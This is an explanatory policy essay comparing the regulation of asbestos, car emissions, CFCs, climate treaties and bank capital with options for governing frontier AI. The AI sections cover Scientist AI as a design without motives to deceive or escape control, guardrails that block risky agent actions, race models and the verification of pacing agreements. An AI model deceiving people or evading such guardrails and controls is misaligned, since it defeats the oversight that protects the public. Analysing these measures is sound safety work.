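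They also saw a risk for Ford, which seemed to be ahead of its rivals in controlling emissions. If another big carmaker failed to meet the standard, the government would probably relax it to a level that company could manage, since it could hardly shut the company down. Ford would then have spent the extra money for nothing. Any technology-forcing rule that applies to a few very large firms has this weakness, because each firm can guess that the government won't enforce the rule if they all fail.

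The court didn't insist on a perfect substitute, though. It would accept buyers having fewer models and less choice of engine, as long as the industry could generally meet the demand for new cars.

Ruckelshaus then granted the delay but set interim limits strict enough that most 1975 cars needed a catalytic converter, a device that cleans the exhaust. Further postponements followed, and the full limits on carbon monoxide and unburned fuel took effect only in the early 1980s. Meanwhile, Honda had developed an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter. So Congress got the technology it wanted, but several years late. As with the asbestos ban, the limits also covered imports, so they didn't put American carmakers at a disadvantage at home.

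### Safer designs for AI

A substitute for today's most capable AI models would have to do much of the same work with less danger. These models increasingly act as agents: they pursue a goal over many steps, use software tools and make decisions along the way. Researchers have proposed at least two kinds of system that could take over some of this work.

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. If the design worked, the system would have no goals of its own, and so no motive to deceive people or escape their control.

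Scientist AI could replace an agent when the user only needs an answer, such as which of several drugs is most likely to work. It couldn't directly replace an agent that writes, tests and installs software, and much of the commercial value of frontier AI lies in such work. Users could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action.

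Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was too high. In that role it would be a remedy rather than a substitute, because the agent would still do the work.

The second proposal relies on mathematical proof. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, described what they call "guaranteed safe AI". It needs a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI affects, a precise statement of what the AI must not do there, and a program that checks a proof that the AI will comply. For an electricity grid, the model would describe how power flows, and the statement might forbid overloading any line. Such a system could run a grid or a factory in place of a general-purpose agent.

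Researchers have produced such proofs for small systems. In 2017 a Stanford University team proved some safety properties of experimental neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model. Engineers might avoid having to verify a huge model by asking it to write a small control program and a proof that the program is safe. AI has become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so this part of the plan looks far more practical than it did in 2024.

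The other parts remain difficult. A proof applies only to the mathematical model of the world, and it may be worthless if the model is wrong. Engineers can describe the flow of electricity quite accurately, but nobody can write equations for how people will respond to an email, or define precisely what counts as helping someone build a weapon. The method therefore suits machines much better than it suits a general assistant.

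As of December 2026, the leading AI models on the market don't follow either design. The paper on Scientist AI is a research plan and doesn't report a working system of frontier size. Without one, nobody can measure how much performance users would give up. The loss could be large even for a guardrail. If an agent needs 100 harmless steps to finish a job, and the guardrail has an independent 1% chance of mistakenly blocking each one, only about 37% of jobs would finish without an interruption. With an error rate of 0.1%, about 90% would.

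Under the EU's test for chemicals, neither design would count as a suitable alternative to a frontier agent, because both are still in research. Under the American test, the answer would depend on when a ban took effect. The CFC phase-out gives a rough idea of how long replacement can take. Developed countries completed it about nine years after the Montreal Protocol, even though chemists had known the relevant families of molecules for half a century.

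AI researchers also have a harder target, because frontier models improve every few months, while CFC-12 was the same product in 1996 as in 1987. A safer design that took three years to match today's agents might still be too weak to compete with the agents on sale by then. Unless research on safer designs speeds up greatly, more dangerous systems will probably arrive before a general substitute does. A government could make a timely substitute more likely by paying for that research or by slowing development of the leading design, though the second option has a safety cost of its own.

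### Which technology to support

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) uses a formal model, inspired by the debate over AI, to show that it isn't always right for a government to support the safer technology. In the model, two technologies compete for scientists and users, and each has the same chance of proving harmful. People can find out whether a technology is harmful only by using it.

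Society can prepare for bad news about the leading technology by developing an alternative, or by improving the leading technology until it is worth having despite the harm. In Gans's model, each research success adds Δ to a technology's value, and any harm subtracts δ, which is between Δ and 2Δ. If Δ is $10 billion and δ is $15 billion, a harmful technology with one success does $5 billion more harm than good, so society should abandon it. A second success makes it worth keeping, with a net benefit of $5 billion.

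In the model, people also learn nothing about a technology they don't use. Suppose each of two technologies has a 40% chance of being harmful. If everyone uses the first for a period and no harm appears, its chance of being harmful falls to zero, while the other's stays at 40%. If each has half the market and neither causes harm, both chances fall to 25%. The EPA faced a similar problem when it knew far more about the dangers of asbestos brakes than about those of their replacements.

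Gans concludes that governments should often make companies pay for harm after it occurs rather than ban a technology in advance. His assumptions suit moderate, reversible harms. If a failure could kill millions of people, δ would be far more than 2Δ, and no realistic improvement would make the technology worth its harm. A government also couldn't safely wait to learn about such a failure from the technology's use. In the model, both technologies start with the same chance of causing harm, whereas researchers proposed Scientist AI because they had reasons to think it would be safer than an agent.

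Waiting can also make the leading technology hard to replace. Gans gives the example of nuclear reactors. Early heavy-water reactors were cheaper to run than light-water reactors and probably safer. But the United States chose light-water reactors for its submarines, private companies built on that work for civilian power stations, and the other designs fell behind, except in Canada. A government that wants a safer kind of AI to be available in ten years may therefore have to support it well before it can compete.

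A government could also create a first market for the safer design. A regulator might require power grids to use provably safe controllers after a fixed date, or favor systems that only answer questions, rather than agents, for tasks where an agent adds little. This would cost far less than banning frontier agents. But the aerosol ban produced no new refrigerants, and a narrow rule would similarly do little to replace general-purpose agents unless developers expected it to be extended to them.

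## What rival countries are expected to do

A government that supports a safer kind of AI, or forbids a dangerous one, has to guess what other countries will do. If other countries keep the dangerous technology, they may take customers from the country that gave it up, expose that country to the danger anyway, or both.

A foreign frontier AI model could win customers from a safer American one, and an accident or attack involving the foreign model could also do damage in America.

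In the invented figures used earlier for the accounting rule, a country loses $4 billion a year if it adopts the safety rule alone and gains $8 billion if its rival adopts it too. A government that has to commit before it knows whether the rival will follow should go ahead only if it thinks the chance is better than one in three. If it can make the rule lapse when the rival refuses, it needs less confidence.

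### A race with a shared danger

The rival also has to guess what the first country will do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking AI firms that watch each other and can change their speed of development at any time. The economists think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each developer chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing developer's capability.

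There is no danger while the more advanced developer stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both developers face a risk of disaster, which may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits, whoever caused it. Pausing doesn't remove the risk at once, because existing models remain dangerous until the threshold rises to their level.

A developer's profit rises at a rate α with each unit of its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with each unit of its rival's. Each developer's profit grows at α − β if both race, but at only g(α − β) if both keep to the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

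Suppose the developers start level with each other and with the threshold, and discount future profit at a yearly rate r. Suppose also that disaster arrives at a constant yearly rate λ, the hazard, whenever the frontier is above the threshold. The hazard reduces the value of future profit just as a higher discount rate would. Each dollar of current yearly profit is then worth

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

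pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth each developer gives up when both slow down. If the hazard rises with the gap, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, which is Fudenberg and Koh's term for the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

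If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, profits grow at 20% a year when both race and 10% when both pace. Joint pacing is worth more than joint racing once the effective hazard exceeds 0.1 a year, which is roughly a 9.5% chance of disaster each year.

### Why both may race anyway

A developer can't get the benefits of joint pacing just by slowing down. If it is level with a rival that keeps racing, slowing down doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival advances the frontier as fast as before. A developer that is ahead can hold the frontier at the threshold only until the rival catches up.

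The leader also gives up more growth if it slows down alone. When both developers slow down, each loses some growth from its own progress but suffers less from the other's. A leader that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α without that benefit. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.3, it loses 0.25 a year, compared with 0.1 if both slow down. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium, an outcome that neither developer can improve on by changing course alone, until the effective hazard exceeds 0.25.

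The table applies these formulas with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 0.3. All the inputs are invented.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of disaster in a year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.10 | 9.5% | 5.0 | 5.0 | Either |
| 0.20 | 18.1% | 5.0 | 3.3 | Either |
| 0.30 | 25.9% | 5.0 | 2.5 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.2, both developers would be much better off pacing, and each will pace if it expects the other to respond in kind. But each will race if it expects the other to race regardless, even if neither is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

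A larger β widens the range of hazards at which either joint pacing or racing is possible. If β rises to 0.45, joint pacing becomes worthwhile at a hazard of only 0.025, but racing can still persist up to 0.25. Rivals that fear each other's progress more have more to gain from a joint slowdown, but they can remain stuck in a race at the same levels of danger as before. A larger β may well describe governments better than firms. But a government should also count its citizens' deaths, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing is easier to sustain if players care about losses beyond their own profits.

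Faster safety research helps because it reduces the growth that developers give up. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the first cutoff falls from 0.1 to 0.04 and the second from 0.25 to 0.1. But when the hazard rises steadily with the gap, a race is still possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as a racing developer. The leader may also prefer to keep racing if capability starts far above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of danger and lost growth.

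### Progress that a rival can't see

In the basic model, each developer can see exactly how capable the other is. But companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, before a rival can observe a new capability and before that capability produces profit or danger.

A developer that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead of L(1 − g), where L is the time its rival takes to notice and g is the paced speed as a fraction of full speed. If g is 0.5 and L is six months, the developer gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap. A hidden gain of that size would matter when the American lead is only some months.

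The greater the danger, the more secrecy an agreement can withstand. In the example above, joint pacing holds at a hazard of 0.2 if the lag is at most about 4.6 years. At a hazard of 0.12, barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, the limit is about eight months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold with any lag. Transparency therefore matters most when the parties think the danger is only moderate.

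### An experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simpler race. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more than twice as much, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won 100 units of the game's currency, and players who tied shared the prize.

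A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The chance of this was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they chose unsafe development. If the maximum was 60%, a player who chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. A third group, added later with a maximum of 10%, behaved differently from the other two. Most of the analysis suggests that this group took more risks, although one figure caption reverses the difference.

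Looking for other patterns, the researchers found that players who had just chosen safe development had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to unsafe if their opponent had chosen unsafe rather than safe. In a second statistical model, the ratio was about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Players who had just chosen unsafe development showed no such tendency.

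The experiment offers some support for the idea that people race when their rivals do, though it wasn't designed to test that. It can't show whether a shared danger would restrain them, because the players risked only their own winnings. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, one developer's recklessness can ruin both.

### Trade limits and payments in the Montreal Protocol

A treaty can change what a rival country stands to gain, as well as what it expects other countries to do. The Montreal Protocol did this through trade restrictions and, later, funding.

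*Article 4*, in the original text published by the United Nations Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's taking effect. Members would then list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those as well, unless they had objected to the list. Within five years they had to decide whether they could also ban imports of goods made with the chemicals. They agreed not to give new subsidies for exporting CFC-making equipment to non-members, and to discourage exports of the technology.

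A country outside the treaty could still sell to members if it supplied data showing that it met the limits and the members determined that it was complying fully. The penalty was therefore for using the chemicals freely rather than for staying outside the treaty.

These rules also reassured companies that had to give up CFCs. As Sunstein recounts, DuPont warned that production would move to countries that hadn't signed unless participation was broad. A ban on imports from those countries made moving there less profitable.

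But trade restrictions had little force against countries that could make their own CFCs. DeSombre explains that a country that used CFCs but didn't make them had to join the treaty to be sure of its supply, whereas China and India could make their own and might have supplied a separate bloc outside it. Forecasters expected those two countries to consume a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. The treaty offered developing countries a ten-year grace period, but Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users among them that had joined when negotiators began work on its first major revision.

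Developing countries became more willing to join the Montreal Protocol once richer countries agreed to pay for them to switch to safer chemicals. Governments created the Multilateral Fund for this purpose in 1990. Richer and poorer countries each had half the seats on its executive committee, and any vote required a majority of both groups. China joined the treaty immediately, India and Brazil followed in 1992, and almost all other developing countries joined eventually.

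By early 1999, donors had contributed more than $847 million to the fund. The EPA had estimated that international action would be worth about $2.2 trillion more to Americans than American cuts alone. Part of that gain depended on Europe, which didn't need to be paid, but the fund still looks very cheap for the United States.

The payments also rewarded some delay. During the grace period, developing countries could legally increase their use of CFCs and later receive help to give them up. In 1996 China asked for money to convert one plant making halons, fire-fighting chemicals that also destroy ozone, while it was building others. The fund's committee stopped this by refusing to pay for converting plants built after August 1995. Countries that offer to pay a rival for restraint need to set a starting date before the rival has time to expand.

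Countries can also expand an activity before they begin negotiating limits on it. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003) found evidence in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* that world CFC production rose as the talks approached, because a country with higher past output could hope for a higher limit. An AI treaty that based each country's limit on its existing computing power would give countries the same incentive to add computing power before the talks.

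### Countries that did more than they had promised

Many countries cut CFCs earlier and further than the Montreal Protocol required. If they would have made these cuts without a treaty, their rivals' conduct may have mattered less than the treaty's trade rules and payments suggest.

In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) found that countries' cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s were consistent with each government pursuing its own interest and taking the others' behaviour as given. Sunstein relies on this work when he argues that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. For the United States, at least, the benefits of cutting CFCs exceeded the costs even if no other country cut them.

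The data behind the finding are in dispute. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, pointed out that many of the emissions figures were estimates used to fill gaps in the records. These estimates showed larger cuts than governments reported to the United Nations. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that the estimates were the right data to use because they were what policymakers had at the time. That may justify using the estimates to study what governments believed, but it doesn't establish how much governments actually cut.

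Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. Sunstein also concedes that some of the early cuts may have happened only because governments knew obligations were coming.

DeSombre reports that most rich countries later finished their phase-outs ahead of schedule too, but by then they had substitutes, and some taxed CFCs heavily. The early cuts are good evidence that governments will exceed their promises when a rule costs little and protects their own people, but much weaker evidence of what they will do when a rule would make their country lose its lead in an important industry.

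### Kyoto and the Senate's conditions

Climate change was a harder case. In December 1997, governments meeting in Kyoto agreed that developed countries would cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The American target was a 7% cut. Developing countries, including China and India, accepted no limits.

American senators had already objected to such terms. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), known as the Byrd–Hagel resolution, warned that developing countries' emissions could overtake those of the United States and other rich countries as early as 2015, and that unequal treatment could harm American jobs and trade. The senators therefore feared that rivals would offset American emissions cuts and also take American business.

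In 1997, the U.S. Senate advised the president not to sign any agreement that set new limits on developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions unless it also set specific, scheduled limits for developing countries "within the same compliance period". It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, even if developing countries accepted equal obligations. The resolution passed 95–0, with five senators not voting (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). It wasn't legally binding, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.

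President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but promised not to seek the Senate's approval without meaningful participation by developing countries. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the treaty, saying that it exempted 80% of the world and would seriously harm the U.S. economy.

Sunstein notes that the Montreal Protocol would also have failed the Senate's test, since it gave developing countries an extra ten years. Yet the Senate approved it unanimously in 1988. The Montreal Protocol set later limits for those countries, whereas Kyoto set none, but the main difference was probably the cost. Senators could accept giving poorer countries more time when a rule was cheap and worth adopting alone, but they wanted equal obligations from the start when it was expensive and its benefits depended on every country taking part.

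Kyoto also gave American politicians little reason to think other countries were making a comparable sacrifice. Russia's target was its 1990 level of emissions, but economic decline had already cut its emissions to about 70% of that level, and Russia could sell the surplus permits. Germany had already met its target because industry in the former East had collapsed. And Kyoto, unlike Montreal, had no trade penalties for countries that broke its terms.

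### Proposals to pace frontier AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh write that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. An open letter with more than 1,300 signatures urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

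A company that slows down alone can't expect its rivals to slow down as much. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, if the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that serves their joint interests, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, so the risk falls much less.

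Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions, not estimates of the real danger. The comparison between a common rule and a single company's restraint is more useful than the exact figures. An American rule that slowed every American company would not cover Chinese developers, so the United States would be in the position of the one company that slowed down.

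The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Even a rule requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%.

President Trump's rejection of global controls on AI has ruled out an international limit for now. Chinese officials who believe him will expect the United States to race no matter what China does. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, that belief alone makes racing China's best response. China's racing would then seem to show that Trump was right to reject controls.

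China has called for international governance of AI, which is different from offering to slow down. In its July 2025 action plan, China favoured cooperation through the United Nations, common safety standards and wider access to AI for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the same time. Yet China, like the United States, didn't sign the September 2026 call for binding safety measures.

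Officials from the two governments held a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it produced no joint commitments. In September 2026 the governments were discussing a channel for raising concerns. It could keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack and help each find out whether the other might accept a limit, but it wouldn't oblige either to slow down.

A conditional measure would fit this situation better than a unilateral one. The United States could offer to limit its developers for as long as China limited its own. Only a few countries can build AI near the frontier, so the Senate's demand for equal obligations over the same period would be easier to meet than it was at Kyoto, where 129 countries counted as developing.

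The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, much as the Montreal Protocol's members restricted trade in CFCs. China could escape the CFC restrictions by complying with the treaty's limits, but slowing its AI developers wouldn't entitle it to more American chips. The United States could also offer China some chips if it slowed its AI developers, although those chips would help China compete in AI if the agreement collapsed. Like the CFC trade limits, the offer would become less persuasive as China learned to make its own chips.

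### Whether either side could check

An agreement to slow down depends on whether each government can tell if the other is keeping it. Fudenberg and Koh show that two developers can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any violation, but the threat works only if they can detect violations. The paper also mentions proposals to enforce US–Chinese cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres, and these threats too require detecting violations.

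Even CFCs were hard to control. DeSombre describes smugglers who passed off new CFCs as recycled ones, or declared that a cargo was only passing through a country and then sold it there. Industry estimates suggested that as much as 20% of the CFCs in use came from the black market. One American government scientist warned that cheating of just 10% could stop CFC levels in the upper atmosphere from falling.

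The agreement to ban CFCs survived partly because cheating damaged it only gradually and left evidence in the atmosphere. In the 2010s, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China using air measurements from South Korea and Japan, without entering a Chinese factory.

AI leaves less evidence of this kind. Satellites can find large data centres, and their electricity use gives some idea of how much computing they do, but neither shows whether the computers are training a new model or serving customers. A limit on computing power would also become less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same chips, as Chinese companies did under American export controls.

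A limit on what companies release is much easier to check than a limit on training, since anyone with access to a released model can test it. But a release limit does little to slow the race. A training limit would slow it more, although inspectors would need access to the laboratories.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators from outside organisations such as METR work inside AI companies and track their unreleased models. To do the same between countries, China and the United States would each have to let foreign inspectors, or a neutral body both trusted, into laboratories that hold commercial and military secrets. Each country would worry that an inspector might steal a method worth more than the lead the country was trying to protect.

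Inspectors' mistakes would be a problem too. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each year of reporting a violation that never happened. If one report is enough to restart the race permanently, an agreement that both sides keep has only a 59% chance of lasting five years. Governments would do better to respond to a first report with another inspection or a temporary increase in speed, even though a milder response would deter cheating less.

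The two governments could test such methods before either accepted a limit. For example, each might let inspectors try to work out what one data centre was doing, then compare their answer with the operator's records. Neither country would lose much of its lead, and both would get an estimate of how long a hidden project could go unnoticed.

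## How much freedom the regulator has

Inspectors and the officials who write the technical limits would probably work for a regulator. A regulator has some freedom to decide how strict a rule should be, but the legislature that gave it this power can overrule it, cut its budget or abolish it. In *Capital Rules* (2004), the political scientist David Singer explains how fear of such intervention influences the rules a regulator chooses, and when that fear leads the regulator to want an international standard.

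### The acceptable range

In Singer's model, the legislature leaves the regulator alone until enough people complain. If the rules are laxer than some point A, banks fail, and voters who lose money or jobs demand action. If the rules are stricter than some point B, banks lose so much business that they demand relief. Singer calls the range between A and B the regulator's "win-set", and a regulator that stays inside it keeps its independence.

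Both points can move. When banks fail or seem likely to, voters tolerate less risk, so A moves towards stricter rules. When foreign banks with laxer rules take customers, domestic banks object to rules they used to accept, so B moves towards laxer ones. The table shows both shifts with invented capital requirements, expressed as percentages of a bank's risk-weighted assets.

| Situation | A | B | Acceptable range |
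|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, with little foreign competition | 5% | 9% | 5–9% |
| Bank failures alarm voters | 8% | 9% | 8–9% |
| Foreign banks with less capital take business | 5% | 7% | 5–7% |
| Both at once | 8% | 7% | None |
| Both, but foreign banks must now meet the same minimum | 8% | 9% | 8–9% |

When banks are failing and also face foreign competition, any capital requirement the regulator picks will anger voters, banks or both. An international standard solves this problem because banks lose less business to foreign competitors that have to hold the same capital. Singer therefore expects regulators to seek a standard when confidence in financial firms is falling and competition from less regulated foreign firms is growing. A regulator with a wide range of acceptable requirements has little reason to seek one, since it would give up the freedom to change its own rules.

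This regulator considers who will complain, whereas a regulator following the accounting rule compares expected harm with cost. If a danger grows without causing any failures, A doesn't change, and the regulator can keep a rule that is much too weak without any political trouble.

### Bank capital after the 1982 debt crisis

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could no longer pay its foreign debts, and other countries soon had the same difficulty. The nine largest American banks had lent developing countries nearly three times their own capital, so widespread default could have ruined them. When the Reagan administration asked Congress for $8.4 billion for the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in such trouble, many members saw the request as a bailout for the banks. Congress approved the money in 1983 but also required regulators to set minimum capital levels for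 banks, and officials to encourage other countries to strengthen their own requirements. The following year the authorities had to rescue Continental Illinois, one of the largest American banks, and Johnson Matthey Bankers in London.

Meanwhile, Japanese banks were expanding in both countries with much less capital. Suppose shareholders expect a return of 15% and lenders to the bank accept 5%. A bank that has to raise its capital from 4% of its loans to 8% then needs to charge about 0.4 percentage points more interest, a difference that a large company choosing between two banks would notice.

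American and British regulators were therefore under pressure from both sides. In January 1987 they announced a bilateral agreement on common capital rules and implicitly threatened to exclude banks whose home countries didn't adopt similar ones. No large international bank could easily give up New York and London. Japan joined the negotiations and won a concession that let its banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital. In July 1988 the Basel Committee published the first Basel Accord, which required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

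Singer's model explains well who wanted the agreement. Japan's regulators were reluctant, and they had neither a banking crisis nor foreign competitors undercutting their banks. The model doesn't by itself explain why they gave in, which had more to do with access to American and British customers.

### Why the securities talks failed

Securities regulators held similar talks between 1988 and 1992 about capital requirements for firms that trade shares and bonds. British regulators wanted an agreement. London had opened its stock market to foreign firms in 1986, and its own firms now had to compete with them. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already had strict capital rules, and its chairman, Richard Breeden, rejected a compromise that he thought would set requirements too low.

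In Singer's account, the SEC was free to refuse a common standard. American securities firms were competing successfully under its rules, and the public had enough confidence in the firms that Congress wasn't threatening to intervene. A common standard would have restricted the SEC without solving any problem it had.

The fit is less neat than that suggests. Share prices crashed in October 1987, and Drexel Burnham Lambert, a major American securities firm, collapsed in February 1990, in the middle of the talks. Someone who knew only about these events might have expected A to rise and the SEC to become keener on a standard. Drexel's collapse cost taxpayers nothing, so it may well have given voters little to be angry about, but that explanation is easier to give once we know the talks failed. Nobody can observe A or B directly, so Singer, who interviewed thirty current and former regulators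 and financial executives, had to infer them from the history he was explaining.

### Other explanations of the Basel Accord

The political scientist Ethan Kapstein, writing in 1989 and 1992, gave more weight to what central bankers learned. The debt crisis convinced them that banks everywhere had too little capital and that one bank's failure could spread abroad. But they disagreed about the remedy, so the United States and Britain had to use their financial power to get a common rule. Kapstein saw regulators as trying to make banking safer, whereas Singer sees them as trying to keep politicians from intervening.

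Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that the Accord was an attempt to shift costs onto foreigners. Congress wanted to satisfy voters by tightening the rules, but it didn't want American banks to lose business. An international standard let it achieve both aims at the expense of Japanese banks, which would otherwise have kept their advantage. On this view, a country might sign the Accord without benefiting from it, because refusing would have left it worse off.

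Beth Simmons, in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), asks whether other countries have an incentive to copy a rule made in the dominant financial centres, and whether those centres suffer if they don't. Countries with low capital requirements had an incentive to keep them low to attract business, which hurt American and British banks. Market forces alone were therefore unlikely to produce a common standard.

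The securities talks help distinguish between these accounts. The United States was at least as powerful in securities as in banking, so if power were enough, the SEC could have tried to impose its own strict rules on other countries. The 1987 crash also gave regulators a shared shock to learn from, but they still didn't agree. Singer better explains why American regulators wanted a standard in banking but not in securities.

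But Oatley and Nabors better explain how the bank talks began. In Singer's account, regulators act to prevent the legislature from intervening. Congress had already intervened in 1983 and asked regulators to get other countries to follow, so American bank regulators were partly following instructions.

### How the bank rules weakened after 2023

In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators proposed their version of the latest Basel standards. It would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by 19%, according to Roland (2026), in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*. The Congressional Research Service gives 9%, which matches a softer version that Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, outlined in September 2024.

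Critics warned that the plan would make loans more expensive and weaken American banks against international rivals, as Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026) recounts. The regulators never finalised it. In March 2026 they proposed a package that would lower the largest banks' requirements by 4.8%. The comparison between 19% and minus 4.8% is a little misleading, because the second figure includes changes that have nothing to do with the Basel standards. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* gives the parts:

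| Proposed change for the largest banks | Effect on required capital |
|---|---|
| New Basel rules | +1.4% |
| Smaller surcharge for banks whose failure would threaten the whole system | −3.8% |
| Easier stress tests (implied by the total) | −2.4% |
| Total | −4.8% |

The Basel rules would still raise requirements slightly, but the other changes would lower them by more. A foreign bank competing with an American one will care about the combined effect.

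Barr, who was still a governor, cast the Federal Reserve's only vote against the package. He estimated that the package and another recent change to borrowing limits would together cut the most important banks' capital by nearly 6%, or $60 billion, and called this "unnecessary and unwise". The Federal Reserve estimated a cut of $20–21 billion for all banks, but that figure left out the stress tests and the borrowing limits.

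The rule still isn't final. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, who replaced Barr as head of supervision, told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on it by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026). Bankers and lawyers no longer expect major changes to the text, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026).

Singer's model explains part of this reversal. The bank failures of 2023 made voters less tolerant of risk for a while, and then the alarm faded and complaints about competitiveness counted for more. But Congress didn't overrule the regulators. President Trump won the 2024 election and promoted Bowman, and in February 2025 he ordered White House review of the Federal Reserve's rules for banks. A U.S. regulator has to stay within a range of policies that both the president and Congress accept, and an election can move that range even when the danger and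 the competition haven't changed.

### Waiting for Washington

The European Union has applied most of the latest Basel standards since January 2025. It delayed only the rules on market risk, the risk that shares, bonds and other assets a bank trades will fall in value. Britain's longest delay was also for rules on trading, a business in which banks easily lose customers to foreign competitors.

A 2024 law lets the European Commission postpone the market-risk rules by up to two years, and soften them for up to three, if other countries' rules put European banks at a disadvantage. The rules therefore depend partly on what other countries do. The Commission used both years of delay, citing the United States in particular.

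In June 2026, the European Commission could no longer delay the new rules, so it moved to soften them. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) lets a bank whose capital requirements would rise under the rules apply a multiplier that cancels the increase. Each bank recalculates its own multiplier every three months. The relief runs from January 2027 to the end of 2029, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Wilkes (2026) reports in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission also plans lasting changes to keep pace with the United States.

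Each relaxation has made the next easier to justify. Banks that want to use their own models must pass a test of whether the models account for actual profits and losses. The Commission made this test non-binding for three years, pointing out that other countries had done so, at least temporarily. Two weeks later, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority proposed extending its planned non-binding period from one year to three, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026). The regulator also proposed requiring less price data for some of the assets banks trade least.

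In 1987 the United States used the importance of its market to make other countries' bank rules stricter, but that importance is now making them laxer. A common standard restores a regulator's freedom only while the countries with the largest markets keep to it, and the Basel Committee can't compel them to.

American delay didn't force every regulator to wait. Canada and Japan have applied even the market-risk rules, although their banks face American competitors too. Singer's model might explain this if their banks had less trading business to lose or their politicians were less receptive to complaints, but that would need evidence.

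### What the law tells a regulator to care about

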